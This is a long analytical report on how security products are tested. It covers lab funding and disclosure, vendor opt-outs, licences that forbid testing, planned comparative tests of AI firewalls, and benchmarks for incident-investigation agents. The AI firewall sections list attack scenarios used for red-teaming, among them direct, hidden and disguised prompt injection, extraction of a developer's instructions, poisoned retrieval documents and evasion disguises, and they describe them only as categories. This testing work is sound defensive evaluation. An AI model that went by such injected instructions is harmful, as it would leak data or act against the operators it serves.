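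SE Labs also shows its evidence to two research firms, Gartner and Forrester, before publication. Their review should catch scoring errors, but it is a weaker check on the lab's choice of attacks. Both firms also have security vendors as clients.

SE Labs hasn't said in its announcements who pays for PIVOT. SE Labs' *Our services* shows that the lab sells advice, evaluation and quality assurance to security vendors, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with them even if entry is free. Simon Edwards, its chief executive, has said that all the lab's endpoint protection tests have followed AMTSO's testing standard since 2018. If PIVOT does too, SE Labs will have to state in the final report how it funded the work.

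### Which results the public sees

Labs differ a great deal in what they publish about products that do badly.

For its *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026), the Austrian lab AV-Comparatives ran a 14-stage attack against EDR products and recorded whether each product raised an alert at each stage or only kept data that an analyst could find later. It switched off the products' blocking functions so that the attack would run to the end, and it also checked how they reacted to harmless administrative work. The design is sensible, but the lab gives no figure for how many products took part beyond "a large number". Its press release (AV-Comparatives, 2026) promises "no cherry-picking", which may be true of the stages within the attack, but the lab names only the nine products that passed and not the ones that failed.

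Suppose a market has 40 products, and a lab publishes the names of nine that passed its test. A retailer is considering a product that isn't on the list.

- If 12 products entered, three failed and 28 stayed away. An unlisted product picked at random has about a 10% chance of having failed.
- If 30 products entered, 21 failed and ten stayed away. The chance is now about 68%.

The published list would be the same in both cases. Passing also means less if nine out of 12 passed than if nine out of 30 did.

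The total number of entrants would help even without the names. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) gives that total for another test, reporting in its headline that 11 of 14 products passed. With those figures, an unlisted product in the invented market would have about a 10% chance of having failed.

Publishing only successes also rewards vendors for entering many tests. Suppose a mediocre product has a 20% chance of passing any one test, and its vendor enters five. If the results are independent, the vendor has a 67% chance of earning at least one certificate to advertise.

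AV-Comparatives gives detailed feedback to vendors that fail, and some of them probably wouldn't enter if a bad result became public. If the feedback leads to a better product, that vendor's customers benefit, but a private failure doesn't help anyone choosing between products.

The Polish lab AVLab leaves even more to negotiation with vendors. Its *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026) describes a more traditional test, in which the lab collects malicious files from public feeds and decoy machines, runs each one on an unprotected computer to confirm that it does harm, and then downloads it simultaneously on machines running the competing products. If a vendor disputes a miss, the two sides can agree to remove the file from the test, publish the vendor's results anonymously, or not publish them at all. The methodology also seems to let vendors withdraw after seeing their initial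 results.

These agreements can matter because the margins are small. In 2026 AVLab raised the threshold for its top certificate from 99% to 99.6%. If a product stops 597 of 600 files, it scores 99.5% and falls short. If AVLab agrees to remove one of the three missed files, the product scores 99.7% and gets the certificate. The file may have been a bad test case, and AVLab is right to correct its mistakes. But a vendor will only dispute files that its product missed, so corrections will tend to raise scores.

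| Test | How products enter | What the public learns about poor results |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations | Vendors volunteer | MITRE publishes all results, without a ranking |
| PIVOT | Vendors join, at first by invitation | SE Labs promises to publish all results |
| AV-Comparatives' detection test | Vendors apply | Nothing, because the lab names only products that pass |
| AVLab's malware test | AVLab selects products, or vendors ask to join | AVLab can withhold or anonymise disputed results if the vendor agrees |

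### AMTSO's testing standard

In 2017 AMTSO presented a draft standard for testing anti-malware software, citing several recent controversies over published tests as the reason, according to Global Security Mag's *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards*. A later version, *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), lists 15 people in its working group, including ten from security vendors and two from testing labs. AMTSO has since updated the standard.

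Under the 2019 text, a lab must notify vendors between five business days and two months before a test begins. It must write a test plan that covers the purpose of the test, the method, the scoring, the source of the attacks and the evidence vendors will see. The lab can keep the plan private until the results come out, when AMTSO posts it. In the published results, the lab must disclose how it funded the test, any conflicts of interest, how it obtained the products and what other services it sells to vendors.

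A vendor can ask the lab to leave its product out, but the lab can refuse. The vendor can also become a "participant" at no extra charge. Participants may check that the lab has configured their product correctly, and AMTSO publishes their comments next to the results. In return, they must disclose any feature that interferes with testing and any difference between the tested product and the one customers get. These disclosures are meant to catch what AMTSO calls a "golden sample", a version that the vendor builds to do well in tests but doesn't sell.

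Few vendors seem to find this worthwhile. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) shows that only two of the eight vendors, Avast and Avira, chose to participate. The lab, MRG Effitas, tested products from Microsoft, Bitdefender and the other four anyway, and AMTSO confirmed that the test met its standard. This is an advantage over MITRE's approach, because a vendor can't avoid comparison by declining to participate.

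The lab decides whether vendors can dispute their results, and it may limit disputes to participants or to clients who pay for consulting. If only some vendors could dispute their results, the lab has to say so next to the scores. This rule is useful, but a vendor that paid may still score higher than an equally good competitor that didn't.

The standard also can't fix the problem of missing results. AMTSO doesn't certify private tests. If a lab announces a test but never publishes the results, AMTSO removes the plan from its website, so readers can't count abandoned tests there. AMTSO also warns that its standard covers the fairness and openness of the process and doesn't guarantee accurate results, so a lab could follow every rule and still use outdated attacks.

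The standard wasn't written for AI agents, which AMTSO's agentic guidelines cover separately.

### Licences that forbid testing

A lab that tests a product without the vendor's consent may breach the product's licence, because some software licences prohibit customers from publishing test results without permission, or from testing the product at all. Database companies made such terms notorious in the 1980s, and security vendors have used them too. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, which then owned McAfee, from using a term that barred customers from publishing reviews without its consent. The court found the wording deceptive, so its decision didn't invalidate every such term.

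The best-known dispute over a security test began in February 2017, when NSS Labs was about to publish a comparison of endpoint products that included CrowdStrike's. NSS Labs had obtained the product through a reseller after CrowdStrike refused to take part. CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to stop publication, arguing that NSS Labs had broken its contract and that the test was incomplete. The court declined to intervene, and NSS Labs published the comparison.

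In 2018 NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO under antitrust law. It alleged that the vendors used licence terms to block independent tests and had agreed to boycott labs that didn't follow AMTSO's standard. The defendants denied this. NSS Labs and CrowdStrike settled their dispute in 2019, and NSS Labs retracted its results for CrowdStrike's product. It acknowledged that its testing had been incomplete and that it hadn't properly switched on the product's prevention features. NSS Labs later dropped the antitrust case, and the company closed in 2020. NSS Labs is now active again and is calling for independent tests of AI guardrails, according to TelcoNews UK.

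If vendors can forbid tests, the public will see mostly flattering ones. But NSS Labs did misconfigure the product, which is much more likely when the vendor isn't helping. AMTSO's rules are a reasonable compromise because they let a lab test a product against the vendor's wishes while giving the vendor a way to check the settings.

The compromise has a large gap, though, because AMTSO's ban on interfering with the use of legally obtained products binds only participants. If a vendor declines to become one, its licence still applies, and AMTSO tells labs to obey the law. The gap probably matters more for AI security tools than it did for antivirus software, which a lab could buy in a shop and run on its own computers. Many AI tools run in the vendor's cloud, so the vendor can close the lab's account.

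Before they sign, buyers such as the retailer could ask for a clause that allows them to test the product, hire someone else to test it and share the results with other customers.

### Who pays for tests

Vendors provide much of the money behind public tests, but they seldom simply pay for a score. AV-Comparatives' *Funding* explains that entry to its main public test series is free, and that vendors can pay for feedback afterwards and for the right to use its logos. AVLab charges vendors for continuous participation but not if it includes their products only once. The fee covers detailed technical data and the use of certificates in marketing.

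These arrangements give labs a reason to keep vendors happy. A vendor has little reason to buy a logo for a test it failed, so a lab that sells logos earns more when more products pass. A vendor that keeps getting bad results may also stop buying the lab's advice. A lab could help its clients without falsifying scores, by choosing attacks that most products can handle or settling doubtful cases in their favour.

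The labs' best defense of charging vendors is that few others will pay. The retailer would read a free report, but it wouldn't spend a large part of its security budget on a comparison that its competitors could read too. AV-Comparatives receives subsidies from public bodies, including the European Union and the regional government of Tyrol, and carries out tests that computer magazines commission, but this money only supplements what vendors pay. Vendors also get something legitimate for their fees, since detailed data on a missed attack helps them fix their products.

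Labs also have a reason to be strict, because a certificate that every product gets is worth little. AVLab's higher threshold and the three failures in AV-Comparatives' September test are some evidence that labs are strict in practice. In an AMTSO brochure, Paul Walker of McAfee describes relations between labs and vendors as "much more of a partnership" than before. Working closely helps get the settings right, but buyers might prefer a little more distance between labs and vendors.

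Disclosure helps less than its defenders suggest. AMTSO's standard requires a lab to explain how it funded a test and which other services vendors could have bought, but not how much each vendor spent. A reader may therefore learn that a lab sells consulting to vendors, but not whether the test's winner was its biggest client.

Vendor funding alone is therefore a fairly weak reason to dismiss a result, but it is more worrying when the vendor can also keep a bad result from the public. A vendor-funded test that names every entrant is better evidence than a subsidised one that names only the winners, because the reader can see who lost. The retailer can partly make up for missing results by asking each vendor to list every test it has entered in the past two years, including unpublished ones. A vendor may refuse or leave some out, but leaving tests out would mean misleading a customer directly,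 which is riskier than staying silent about a test that nobody knew it had entered.

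## Comparative tests of AI firewalls

In spring 2026 two testing labs, SecureIQLab and NSS Labs, published methods for testing competing AI firewalls under the same rules. The results could show the retailer how Lakera's firewall compares with its rivals, which a trial of one or two products can't, but neither lab seems to have published results as of early December 2026. The methods are still useful because a buyer can use them to interpret any scores that appear and can borrow parts of them for its own trial.

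### What SecureIQLab set out to test

SecureIQLab considered 18 products, including Lakera's and Akamai's firewalls, Google's Model Armor and Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS. Some vendors sell only AI firewalls, some sell broader AI security suites, and some already filter companies' web traffic and have added protection for AI models. The lab left out tools that look for weak settings but don't block anything. It also left out ordinary web firewalls with no AI-specific logic, which seems fair. F5 (2026), which sells both web and AI firewalls, reports that its web firewall scored 19% against attacks on AI models in another SecureIQLab test, and 97% with its AI firewall added.

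A more serious omission is standalone firewalls for agents and for MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools). One scenario checks whether a manipulated model can trigger an unsafe plugin, but SecureIQLab says it isn't meant to assess dedicated agent firewalls. The retailer could therefore learn something from a good score about protecting its chatbot, but very little about protecting an agent that issues refunds.

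The 24 attack scenarios and eight false positive scenarios fall into four groups.

| What the scenarios cover | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Input from users | 8 attacks | Direct, hidden and disguised prompt injections, payment card numbers, floods of requests |
| Output from the model | 13 attacks | Leaks of customer data, theft of the developer's standing instructions, malicious code in answers, invented citations |
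| Documents the application looks up | 3 attacks | Files with hidden instructions or false business information |
| Legitimate use | 8 harmless | Security training texts, order numbers, long contracts, questions in several languages |

Some of the attack scenarios partly test the application behind the firewall. In one, the model's answer contains a malicious web script, and SecureIQLab says it aims to check "whether the application properly encodes" such content. Encoding is the job of the application's programmers. If the lab's own test application encodes the script properly, the attack will fail whichever firewall is in front of it, and the lab would have to avoid crediting the firewall, just as it would if the model refused a request.

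SecureIQLab's public plan gives each scenario a name and a short objective, and readers have to contact the lab for more detail. The plan omits the number of test inputs per scenario, so readers can't tell how much each result could be due to chance.

### How the test runs

SecureIQLab first builds one or more AI applications and fills them with documents, invented personal data and "canary values", which are made-up strings planted in confidential data. If a canary value appears in an answer, the application has leaked confidential data. SecureIQLab gives each vendor's product a separate environment so that no product can learn from attacks on another.

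The lab then installs each product with the vendor's recommended default settings and adds no rules of its own. It runs a smoke test, a quick check that the product receives the traffic, stops a few obvious attacks and records them. The lab also schedules time for vendors to comment on the settings before the real attacks start. These precautions take little effort and guard against the kind of mistake that NSS Labs made with CrowdStrike's product.

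SecureIQLab uses scripts to send large numbers of attack inputs and human testers to try less predictable tricks. Some attacks spread over several messages that each look harmless on their own. The lab runs every case more than once and measures how much the firewall slows the application.

SecureIQLab then sends each vendor its own preliminary results, which the vendor has two weeks to dispute with evidence. The lab makes the final decision on disputes. It retests only where a vendor shows that the settings were wrong, and it applies any scoring change to every product. This is stricter than AVLab's approach, because a vendor that gets a scoring rule changed also helps its competitors.

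Default settings suit most buyers, who will probably never change them, but they make the comparison harder to interpret. Suppose two vendors sell the same detector, one with a strict default setting and the other with a lenient one. The strict version will block more attacks and more harmless messages. A lab that looked only at attacks would rank it higher, even though a customer could quickly make the two identical by changing the setting. The lab therefore has to measure the attack score and the false positive rate in the same run, with the same settings, and report both.

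### What a score would mean

SecureIQLab gives a product full credit for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for blocking it without logging it, 25% for logging it without blocking it, and no credit for doing neither.

| Outcome | Credit | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked and logged | 100% | 6 | 7 |
| Blocked only | 75% | 2 | 0 |
| Logged only | 25% | 1 | 3 |
| Neither | 0% | 1 | 0 |
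| **Score** | | **77.5%** | **77.5%** |

The scores are equal, but A blocks eight attacks and B blocks seven. B makes up for it by logging all ten, while A logs only seven. If *b* is the share of attacks that a product blocks and *l* is the share that it logs, the rule comes to

score = 0.75*b* + 0.25*l*

Logging three more attacks therefore counts as much as blocking one more. That weighting is wrong for the retailer, because logging the theft of a customer list doesn't undo it. A bank that must reconstruct every incident for its regulator might reasonably prefer B.

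Neither of them can use the score alone to decide which product to buy. A product that scored 77.5% could have blocked anywhere from 70% of the attacks, if it logged them all, to 100%, if it logged only a tenth. The range is narrower for high scores, and a product that scored 95% must have blocked at least 93%. But the best products may be only a point or two apart, so even their scores may not show which of them blocks more.

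SecureIQLab promises to document which tests each product passed, partly passed and failed. This may be less useful than it seems, because "partly passed" would presumably cover both attacks that a product blocked but didn't log and attacks that it logged but didn't block. Product A would have six passes, three partial passes and one failure, while product B would have seven passes, three partial passes and no failures. B would look better even though it lets more attacks through. The lab could easily fix this by publishing separate counts of attacks that were blocked and logged, only blocked, only logged, or neither.

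SecureIQLab also weights results by "risk impact and enterprise relevance" but doesn't give the weights in its plan. Weighting makes sense, since a leaked password is usually worse than an invented citation. But if the lab chose the weights after seeing the results, it could change the ranking without changing any result. There is no sign that the lab intends to do this, and it could remove the doubt by publishing the weights before testing.

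A separate score for "operational efficiency" covers ease of installation, quality of logs and similar matters. These grades depend much more on judgement. One tester might call an installation "seamless", which earns 100%, while another might call it "functional but manual", which earns 75%. Buyers should probably read the comments and ignore the score.

### Harmless messages

SecureIQLab has chosen its false positive scenarios well. They include a training text that explains prompt injection, an order number that a firewall might mistake for a password, and a 16-digit number that isn't a payment card. The retailer's customers will often quote order numbers. About one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes the standard checksum for payment cards, so a firewall also has to look at the surrounding text.

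However, the plan has no rule for how false positives affect the score, and the four outcomes in the scoring table make sense only for attacks. If false positives don't count, a firewall that blocked and logged every message would score 100% for security. SecureIQLab wants to analyse false positive rates, so it would surely notice a product that blocked everything. But a slightly overcautious product could still score a few points higher than a competitor that blocks fewer legitimate messages.

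The retailer also couldn't use the lab's false positive rate to predict its own, because all eight scenarios resemble attacks and most ordinary messages don't. In the earlier example, a rate of 5% meant 49,950 blocked harmless messages a month. If a firewall instead blocked 5% of the harmless messages that resemble attacks and no other harmless messages, and one in 100 of the retailer's harmless messages resembled an attack, it would wrongly block about 500 a month. The lab's rate would still be useful for comparing firewalls.

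### Money and opt-outs

SecureIQLab says it funds the comparison with its own money and that taking part doesn't influence a vendor's score. It then sells vendors the right to use their results in marketing, so, like AV-Comparatives, it earns more when more vendors are pleased with their results.

Palo Alto Networks' *99.07% vault vs. 64.55% screen door* advertises the company's score in SecureIQLab's 2026 test of cloud firewalls next to the much lower average of 64.55%. That average is decent evidence that the lab doesn't give everyone high marks, but a wide gap also makes the result more useful to the winner as advertising.

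SecureIQLab has other business with vendors too. Its *Bridging the Security Intelligence Gap* offers them "brand development through custom individual or comparative testing" under the heading "Elevate Your Brand". The lab also awards badges in four ranks, all of which sound favorable: Leader, Contender, Visionary and Upcomer.

F5 is a customer of this kind. In March 2026 it announced that its AI Guardrails product had blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks (98.36%) in a SecureIQLab test. F5 says it had no part in designing or running the test, but that it "engaged" the lab, which presumably means it paid. Its results page doesn't include a false positive rate. F5 is also listed for the comparative test. In the plan for that test, SecureIQLab says it has no known conflicts of interest "related to the selection of vendors", which doesn't cover how it scores them. None of this shows that the lab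 would favour F5, but readers of the comparison should know about the earlier work.

F5's announcement also shows how much a score depends on the choice of attacks. In the AI Guardrails test, the product stopped 99.33% of prompt injections. In the test that combined it with F5's web firewall, the figure was 95%, so the share that got through was about seven times higher, although the lab and vendor were the same. The combined test was much smaller, with about 2,000 attacks and harmless inputs, most of them apparently aimed at ordinary web applications. Both figures may well be right, but a buyer who saw only one would have a poor idea of the product's general performance.

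SecureIQLab grants a vendor's request to leave the comparative test only if the product is outside the test's scope, the product isn't generally available yet, or the lab decides that publishing the results wouldn't serve the public interest. If the vendor leaves before the lab finishes setting up, the report will list it as "Participant, not tested". If it leaves later, the report will normally list it as "Tested, not published".

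This is better than AV-Comparatives' practice of naming only the products that passed, because readers learn that a result exists. But the timing is odd, because vendors can ask to leave until the dispute period ends, after they have seen their scores. The lab should know whether a product is in scope and on sale before testing starts, so most late exits would have to rely on the public interest, which SecureIQLab doesn't define. The lab could reasonably withhold a result that would show criminals how to get past a widely used firewall. But a vendor with a bad score could make the same argument, and readers would see the same three words either way. Adding the reason to the entry would solve most of the problem.

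### The missing results

AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) gives July 20, 2026 as the planned publication date. No results could be found as of early December, so there are no scores or false positive rates to report, and it isn't clear which of the 18 products SecureIQLab tested.

The lab was still publishing other tests. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab Cloud Web Application and API Protection CyberRisk Methodology v5.0* (2026) records that SecureIQLab published a comparison of 12 web firewalls on August 3. Six of the vendors are also on the list for the AI test: Akamai, Check Point, Cloudflare, F5, Fortinet and Imperva. Only Imperva took up AMTSO's formal participant status, but the lab still published results for the other 11, so it can finish a test without most vendors formally participating.

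A slow timetable explains the lack of published results about as well as vendors blocking embarrassing ones. The web firewall test took more than seven months from its official start to publication. The AI test started in April, and at the same pace its results would have come out in mid-November. SecureIQLab had planned less than four months for the AI test, which covered a newer kind of product, and warned that the dates might change to suit vendors' availability or give them time to fix flaws. If no results have appeared by the spring of 2027, it will be more reasonable to suspect that vendors blocked them.

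In the meantime, buyers have to rely mainly on comparisons by interested parties. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* covers the built-in filters of three cloud platforms and, unlike F5's results page, counts both kinds of error. But Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells a competing product and would have had little reason to publish the study if the built-in filters had proved sufficient.

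### NSS Labs' method

NSS Labs (2026) published its method on April 28. It covers eight dimensions:

- resistance to prompt injection
- prevention of data theft
- resilience of the system
- accuracy in enforcing policies
- security of agents and the tools they call
- logging and auditing
- performance and scale
- integration with different AI models

NSS Labs listed only seven dimensions when it announced the test-equipment company Keysight as the project's lead partner. It later added integration with different models, which is useful because a company may change its chatbot's model several times while keeping the same firewall. The dimension for agents also covers some of what SecureIQLab left out.

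NSS Labs tests each product on the features its vendor has publicly documented, because it doesn't expect any vendor to offer everything. It doesn't plan to name a single winner. This approach is fair to a small company whose product does one thing well, but two products may face different tests, so buyers can't directly compare their totals. A vendor whose agent protection works badly could avoid that test by removing the feature from its documentation, though it would then have to stop advertising the feature too. SecureIQLab's method has a milder version of the same problem, because vendors can apparently skip some areas as long as this is disclosed in the report.

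The lab plans to run hundreds of thousands of attack variations, but variations of one attack are much less informative than different attacks. Suppose a lab disguises 1,000 attacks in the same 200 ways, which makes 200,000 cases. A firewall that misses only one disguise, such as writing the words backwards, misses 1,000 cases and scores 99.5%. But an attacker who discovers that disguise can get all 1,000 attacks past the firewall.

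NSS Labs says in *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection*, which covers a different type of product, that it gives evasion techniques heavy weight because one that works can let a whole class of threats through. If it does the same for AI firewalls, its scores will be more useful than a plain percentage of blocked inputs. Readers should look for a list of the evasion techniques that worked against each product.

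Vendors have had a say in the method. NSS Labs says in *AI Security Is Moving Fast. Evaluation Isn't. That's a Problem* that it developed the method with "the major players" in the market, and it took comments from vendors and buyers until May 15. Knowles (2026) reports in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* that F5, AWS and Microsoft supported an NSS Labs white paper on how to test such products. Vendors know a lot about attacks, so ignoring them would be foolish. But a vendor is likely to suggest tests that its own product can pass, probably in good faith, because its engineers have worked hardest on the threats they consider important.

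F5 contributed to one lab's white paper and is a customer of the other lab. F5's *Setting the standard* (2026) states that no broadly accepted, rigorous standards yet exist for judging whether AI security controls work. F5 published its 98.36% result five days later.

NSS Labs expected to finish testing and publish its reports "later this year", but no results could be found as of early December.

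### Hidden and published test cases

NSS Labs says that vendors don't get "full visibility" into its test cases in advance, but it doesn't specify how much they see, which could be anything from nothing to nearly everything. SecureIQLab publishes its scenarios but withholds the actual inputs, at least from the general public.

The case for keeping test inputs secret is strong for AI firewalls, because many of them rely on a model trained on examples of attacks. A vendor that obtains the test inputs can add them to its training data and raise its score within days, perhaps without getting much better at stopping other attacks. A vendor may also do this unintentionally, because published attacks tend to end up in widely used training datasets.

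Secret test cases can also reveal flaws that vendors don't know about. NSS Labs' *Cyber Assessment Firm Identifies Evasion Vulnerabilities in Enterprise Firewall Products* describes an earlier test of network firewalls in which Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet acknowledged the results, issued updates within a couple of weeks and scheduled retests. If they had known the evasion techniques beforehand, they could have fixed those particular flaws before the test. Customers would have received the same fixes, but the test wouldn't have shown how the firewalls performed against techniques the vendors hadn't prepared for.

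Because the test cases are secret, outsiders can't check the lab's work. Both labs promise repeatable or reproducible tests, but these words can mean different things. A test is repeatable if the same lab gets the same result when it runs the test again, and reproducible if somebody else can run it and get that result. NSS Labs can make its tests repeatable with secret cases, but not reproducible. If a few hundred of its "attacks" were harmless sentences, or if the model would have refused them anyway, an outsider couldn't find out. Labs do make mistakes. NSS Labs, for example, retracted its CrowdStrike results.

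A buyer also needs to know what kinds of attacks a test includes to judge whether those attacks matter to them. The retailer's chatbot answers questions about deliveries. If most of the test consists of attempts to extract source code, the result should matter much less to the retailer than to a software company.

A lab can get most of the benefits of both secret and published test cases by keeping the cases secret during testing and releasing them afterward. To prove that it hasn't altered them, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the set before it starts. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The lab could also use two sets of similar difficulty and publish one in advance. If a product blocks 98% of the published attacks and 80% of the secret ones, its vendor has probably tuned it to the published set, and the buyer should expect a rate closer to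 80%.

A lab can't keep its attacks secret for long. Many AI firewalls run in the vendor's cloud, so the lab has to send its attacks to the vendor's computers, and the vendor may be able to keep them all. The vendor also sees evidence when it disputes a result, and by the time of a retest it may know exactly which attacks to expect. A lab therefore needs new attacks for each round, which is expensive and makes scores from different years hard to compare. If a firewall goes from 90% in 2026 to 95% in 2027, the product may have improved or the new attacks may have been easier. The lab could find out by running the 2026 version against the 2027 attacks, but the old version of a cloud service will usually be gone.

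## Benchmarks of AI agents that investigate security incidents

The retailer also has to decide whether to let an agent close alerts, and tests of AI firewalls don't help with that decision. Much of the public evidence on such agents comes from benchmarks built by universities, AI developers and security vendors. A benchmark can include hundreds of known attacks, while the retailer might see two a month in its own trial. The drawback is that the benchmark's attacks happen on a different network, often an invented one.

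### How a benchmark works

A benchmark for investigation agents needs incidents, logs for the agent to search, an answer key and a grader. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) started with an existing four-day recording of activity on a company network, which included an attack in several stages and notes on which events belonged to it. They replayed the logs through Wazuh, an open-source monitoring program, which raised alerts as it would in a real company. They then matched a sample of these alerts to the notes and identified 225 as related to the attack and 1,022 as harmless.

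The agent receives one alert at a time. It can search the surrounding logs and look up related alerts, then must either escalate or dismiss the alert. It has no access to the answer key. A simple program can grade the answers because there are only two options.

Five common agent designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so current models might do much better. But the design also mattered, because an agent that Tsegai and colleagues designed missed only 3.1% with the same model. The ordinary agents tended to treat an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. One of them dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, and 30.3% when they found some. Having an agent review its own verdict made the results worse. In one case, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong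 ones. In Tsegai and colleagues' design, a separate agent challenges the proposed verdict, and a judge requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert.

The 3.1% result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers diagnosed the problem and tested their remedy on the same alerts, and those alerts were very easy to sort. Two detection rules, both for web server errors, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules and dismissing the rest would miss 2.2% of the attack alerts, raise no false alarms and outperform every agent in the study. The agents did not have this information in advance, but the ease of sorting the alerts makes the ordinary agents' failures look even worse. A high score on a benchmark that one line of code can beat is not good evidence that an agent can investigate.

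### Amazon's SIR-Bench

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested Amazon's incident response agent on 794 cases. The researchers, who work at AWS, derived the cases from 129 patterns in AWS's records of past incidents, after removing anything that could identify a customer.

For each pattern, a program sets up a cloud account that resembles the original one, with similar machines, files and permissions. It then attacks the account from outside, in the original order but faster, which produces genuine logs. An AI model writes variations with different names, regions or techniques. Security engineers rejected about 15% of these because the sequence was unrealistic or left too little evidence. Other cases are false alarms, such as legitimate administrative work that looks like an attack, or files that a company has made public on purpose. The final set has 475 attacks and 319 false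 alarms. One engineer wrote the answer key for each case and another reviewed it.

There are about six cases for every pattern, so these aren't 794 independent tests.

| Measure | What it counts | Result for Amazon's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Triage accuracy | Attacks detected and false alarms rejected | 97.1% of attacks, 73.4% of false alarms |
| Investigation depth | Correct findings that weren't in the alert | 5.67 per case, or 41.9% of those in the answer key |
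| Tool use | Expected tools that the agent used | 100% |

The depth measure is the best idea in SIR-Bench. An agent could learn that alerts about stolen passwords are usually real and escalate them all without investigating. To score well on depth, it has to find out what the attacker did with the password, such as which files they opened, instead of only restating the alert, which Begimher and colleagues call "alert parroting". The tool measure is much less useful, because a strong model uses every expected tool and gets full marks.

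AWS says that experienced human analysts detect 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. By those figures, the agent would detect a larger share of attacks and reject a similar share of false alarms. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from everyday operations, where analysts work under time pressure and on different alerts.

AWS also combines the two rates into one score. If *d* is the detection rate and *r* is the rejection rate, then

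score = 10*dr* / (9*r* + *d*)

The paper prints this formula with the two rates swapped, which would give the agent 0.75, but the reported score of 0.942 fits the version above. The formula gives detection far more weight than rejection because a missed attack usually does more harm than a wasted hour. As a result, false alarms lower the score only a little. An agent that caught every attack and escalated half of all false alarms would score 0.91, above the 0.86 that AWS calculates for humans. The retailer is buying an agent because its analysts can't keep up, so it should look at the two rates separately.

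Some of the detailed results are inconsistent. The agent reportedly made at least five new findings in 68.4% of all attack cases, but in no more than 61.2% of any single category. The reported share of cases with at least three new findings is 64.6%, which is impossible if 68.4% had at least five. The rejection rates for the four categories work out to about 69% overall, not the reported 73.4%. The detection rates for the categories do match the total. The inconsistent totals may combine results from different runs, but buyers have more reason to trust the 97.1% figure than the 5.67 figure.

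The agent did worst on alerts about malicious files, where it rejected only 47.8% of false alarms. AWS attributes this to the logs, which record what happens in a cloud account but not what programs do inside a machine. A better model wouldn't supply the missing data. The retailer should check what its own logs cover before it attributes good or bad results to an agent.

### What these rates mean when attacks are rare

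Attacks make up 60% of the cases in SIR-Bench. The agent escalated 461 attacks and 85 false alarms, so about 84% of its escalations were attacks. That share would probably be much lower in a real queue.

Suppose the retailer has 10,000 alerts and 100 of them are real. The 1% is an assumption, and the true share varies a lot between companies. With the agent's reported rates, the result would be:

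| | Real attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 97 | 2,633 |
| Dismissed | 3 | 7,267 |
| **Total** | **100** | **9,900** |

Under 4% of the escalated alerts are real, so the analysts would read about 28 alerts for each attack they found. The agent would still be useful because it would cut their reading from 10,000 alerts to 2,730, though it would miss three attacks. Human analysts with the rates that AWS gives would do about as badly, since only about 3–4% of the alerts they escalated would be real.

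If 10% of the alerts were real, the figure would rise to about 29%. If only 1% were real, the agent would have to reject 99% of false alarms for half of its escalations to be real. The design by Tsegai and colleagues rejected roughly that share, but on alerts that were much easier to sort.

AWS says its 40% share of false alarms is close to that in production, but Tsegai and colleagues write that most alerts are harmless and only a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins. AWS took its cases from the records of incident responders, who presumably see fewer trivial alerts than a monitoring team, and it turned some false alarms into attacks. The assumed 1% share of real attacks is therefore probably closer to the retailer's queue than AWS's 60%, but the retailer can redo the calculation with its own numbers.

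### Four other benchmarks

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents answer questions from logs. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, and the others are at Pennsylvania State University and elsewhere. They staged eight attacks, including ransomware and the takeover of an email account, on a fictional company, Alpine Ski House. The logs fill 57 tables. An agent starts from one alert and might have to find the identifier of an account that appears in another alert. It isn't told what each table contains, so it has to explore them.

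The researchers linked each alert to the accounts, machines and addresses it mentions, and used the resulting map of each attack to write the questions. They know the shortest route from the starting alert to the answer, so they can give partial credit. A correct answer earns 1 point, an answer that contains only the finding one step before the end earns 0.4, and one that stops two steps short earns 0.16. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average on the 589 test questions, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. These averages include partial credit, so they are not the share of questions answered correctly.

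ExCyTIn-Bench doesn't measure how an agent handles false alarms, because every question is about a real attack. Scores also depend heavily on alerts that other software has already raised. GPT-4o scored 0.260 with all the tables, 0.459 with only the alert tables, and 0.213 without the alert tables. An agent could therefore do well by relying on alerts from existing security software, and still struggle with an attack that triggered none.

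*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and CrowdStrike, is further from an analyst's job. It has 609 multiple-choice questions about what malicious programs did in a test environment and 588 about reports on attackers. A model must select every correct option and no others, with no partial credit. The models scored 23–34% on the malware questions and 43–53% on the reports. These scores are low, but random guessing would get less than 2% on either set.

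*OrgForge-IT* (2026), which presents a benchmark for detecting malicious insiders, criticizes CyberSOCEval because models never have to extract evidence from raw logs. The criticism is largely right, since CyberSOCEval gives the model a record of what a program did and a list of possible answers, whereas an analyst has to decide what to look for. Deason and colleagues accept that multiple choice is less realistic but chose it because the results are easy to repeat and interpret. They also warn against reading the scores as predictions of accuracy in production.

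*Open Security Benchmark* (Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg, 2026) covers weaknesses that exist before an incident. Sola Security, the authors' company, has published 127 questions about the accounts and permissions of an invented company, such as which former employees can still log in to its cloud services. The invented company comes in three sizes, from about 75 employees to about 2,000, which shows whether an agent copes with more data. The paper gives no model scores.

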